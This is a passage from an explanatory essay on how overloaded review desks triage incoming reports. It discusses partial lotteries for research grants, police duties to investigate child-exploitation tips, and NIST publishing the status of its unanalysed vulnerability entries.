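NIST's other two groups fill part of that gap. They depend on where the flawed software runs, so a reporter can't make a flaw more urgent by describing it differently. A reporter can still choose to search for flaws in web browsers, but NIST wants those reports. Other review teams can sort by similar facts. A fraud service can ask the bank whether the money has left the account, and a hotline can check whether an image matches a known one.

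### Drawing lots

Some research funders openly use a partial lottery. Reviewers first reject weak applications and sometimes pick the few outstanding ones for direct funding. The funder then draws lots among the rest. The argument for this is that reviewers can usually tell good proposals from poor ones but can't reliably rank 50 good ones.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. A panel checks only whether an idea is workable and could have a large effect, and every proposal that passes goes into the draw. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation still ranks proposals and uses a lottery only when its panels can't choose between those near the cut-off.

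Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants in 2020. Of the 126 who replied, 63 percent found the lottery acceptable and 25 percent didn't, while 40 percent supported using one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, though some people had hoped it would save researchers time. The British Academy has reported that its awards now reach a wider range of people and universities, but it had no parallel group of applicants chosen the old way. Neither result shows whether a lottery funds better or worse research.

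With a partial lottery, someone still has to read every application to decide which ones enter the draw, so it mainly saves the time that panels would spend arguing over close cases. It also works only if the threshold for entry rejects enough applications. If only 5 percent fell below it, the draw would decide the outcome for almost all of them, and people who sent more applications would have more chances to win.

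A lottery works poorly as the main rule for a desk looking for a few urgent items among a lot of junk, as the example of 100 items shows. But the desk has good reason to read a few randomly chosen items alongside those its rule ranks highest. Like audits of what a machine rejects, these random picks can reveal a kind of genuine report that the rule keeps ranking last.

### A duty to look at everything

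Police may not feel free to leave a tip unread. A US law from 2008 directs the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces to investigate tips, including those from the CyberTipline, and to give priority to leads that might identify or rescue a child. The law sets priorities but doesn't specify when officers may stop. Fear of being sued over a missed tip pushes them towards treating every tip as an obligation.

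If the duty means investigating every tip fully, a busy task force can't meet it. At an average of 85 tips a day, even five minutes on each would take one officer seven hours, not counting time spent requesting warrants. NCMEC sorts reports into referrals and informational ones, which reduces the work, but most reports are still referrals.

A duty to look briefly at every tip is more realistic and can help reviewers choose which tips to read in full. In the example of 100 items, suppose that a quick look takes a tenth as long as a full reading. Looking at every item then takes as long as ten full readings, which leaves time for 30. If those 30 include eight of the ten genuine items, reviewers find twice as many as with first come, first served. The gain disappears if reviewers can't tell a serious tip from a minor one at a quick look, which is a common problem with CyberTipline reports.

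Officers who are officially required to deal with everything, but can't, still have to choose what to deal with, and the requirement gives them good reason to keep quiet about how they choose. A written order of priority, with legal protection for officers who follow it, would let supervisors and courts examine the choice.

### Publishing what goes unread

The biggest problem for NIST's users was not knowing which entries it had skipped. For at least five months in 2025, its public dashboard gave inaccurate figures for how many entries had arrived and how many analysts were working on. The inspector general surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter about the database. Of those who replied, 90 percent were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported on the backlog, and 75 percent said they relied on the database less. These people had already complained, so they don't represent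 all users. Their objection was still reasonable, because a company that knows an entry has no analysis can do its own or buy one.

Since April, each entry has had a status label, and NIST says the dashboard is now accurate in real time. Without the label, a reader could take a missing score to mean that somebody had checked the flaw and found nothing to worry about.

Publishing the rules for what gets read first also helps outsiders challenge bad ones. If a fraud service reported that it never opened complaints about losses under £500, victims' groups could point out that £500 would buy some people a month's food. But fraudsters could also keep each theft below that amount. A hotline faces the same risk if it names the kinds of report it leaves until last.

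A hotline or police force can avoid most of that risk by keeping its exact criteria private and publishing how many items nobody has opened, how old the oldest of them is, and how many it closed unread that year. NIST can safely publish more because the flaws in its database are already public, and attackers can read the entries even if no analyst has.
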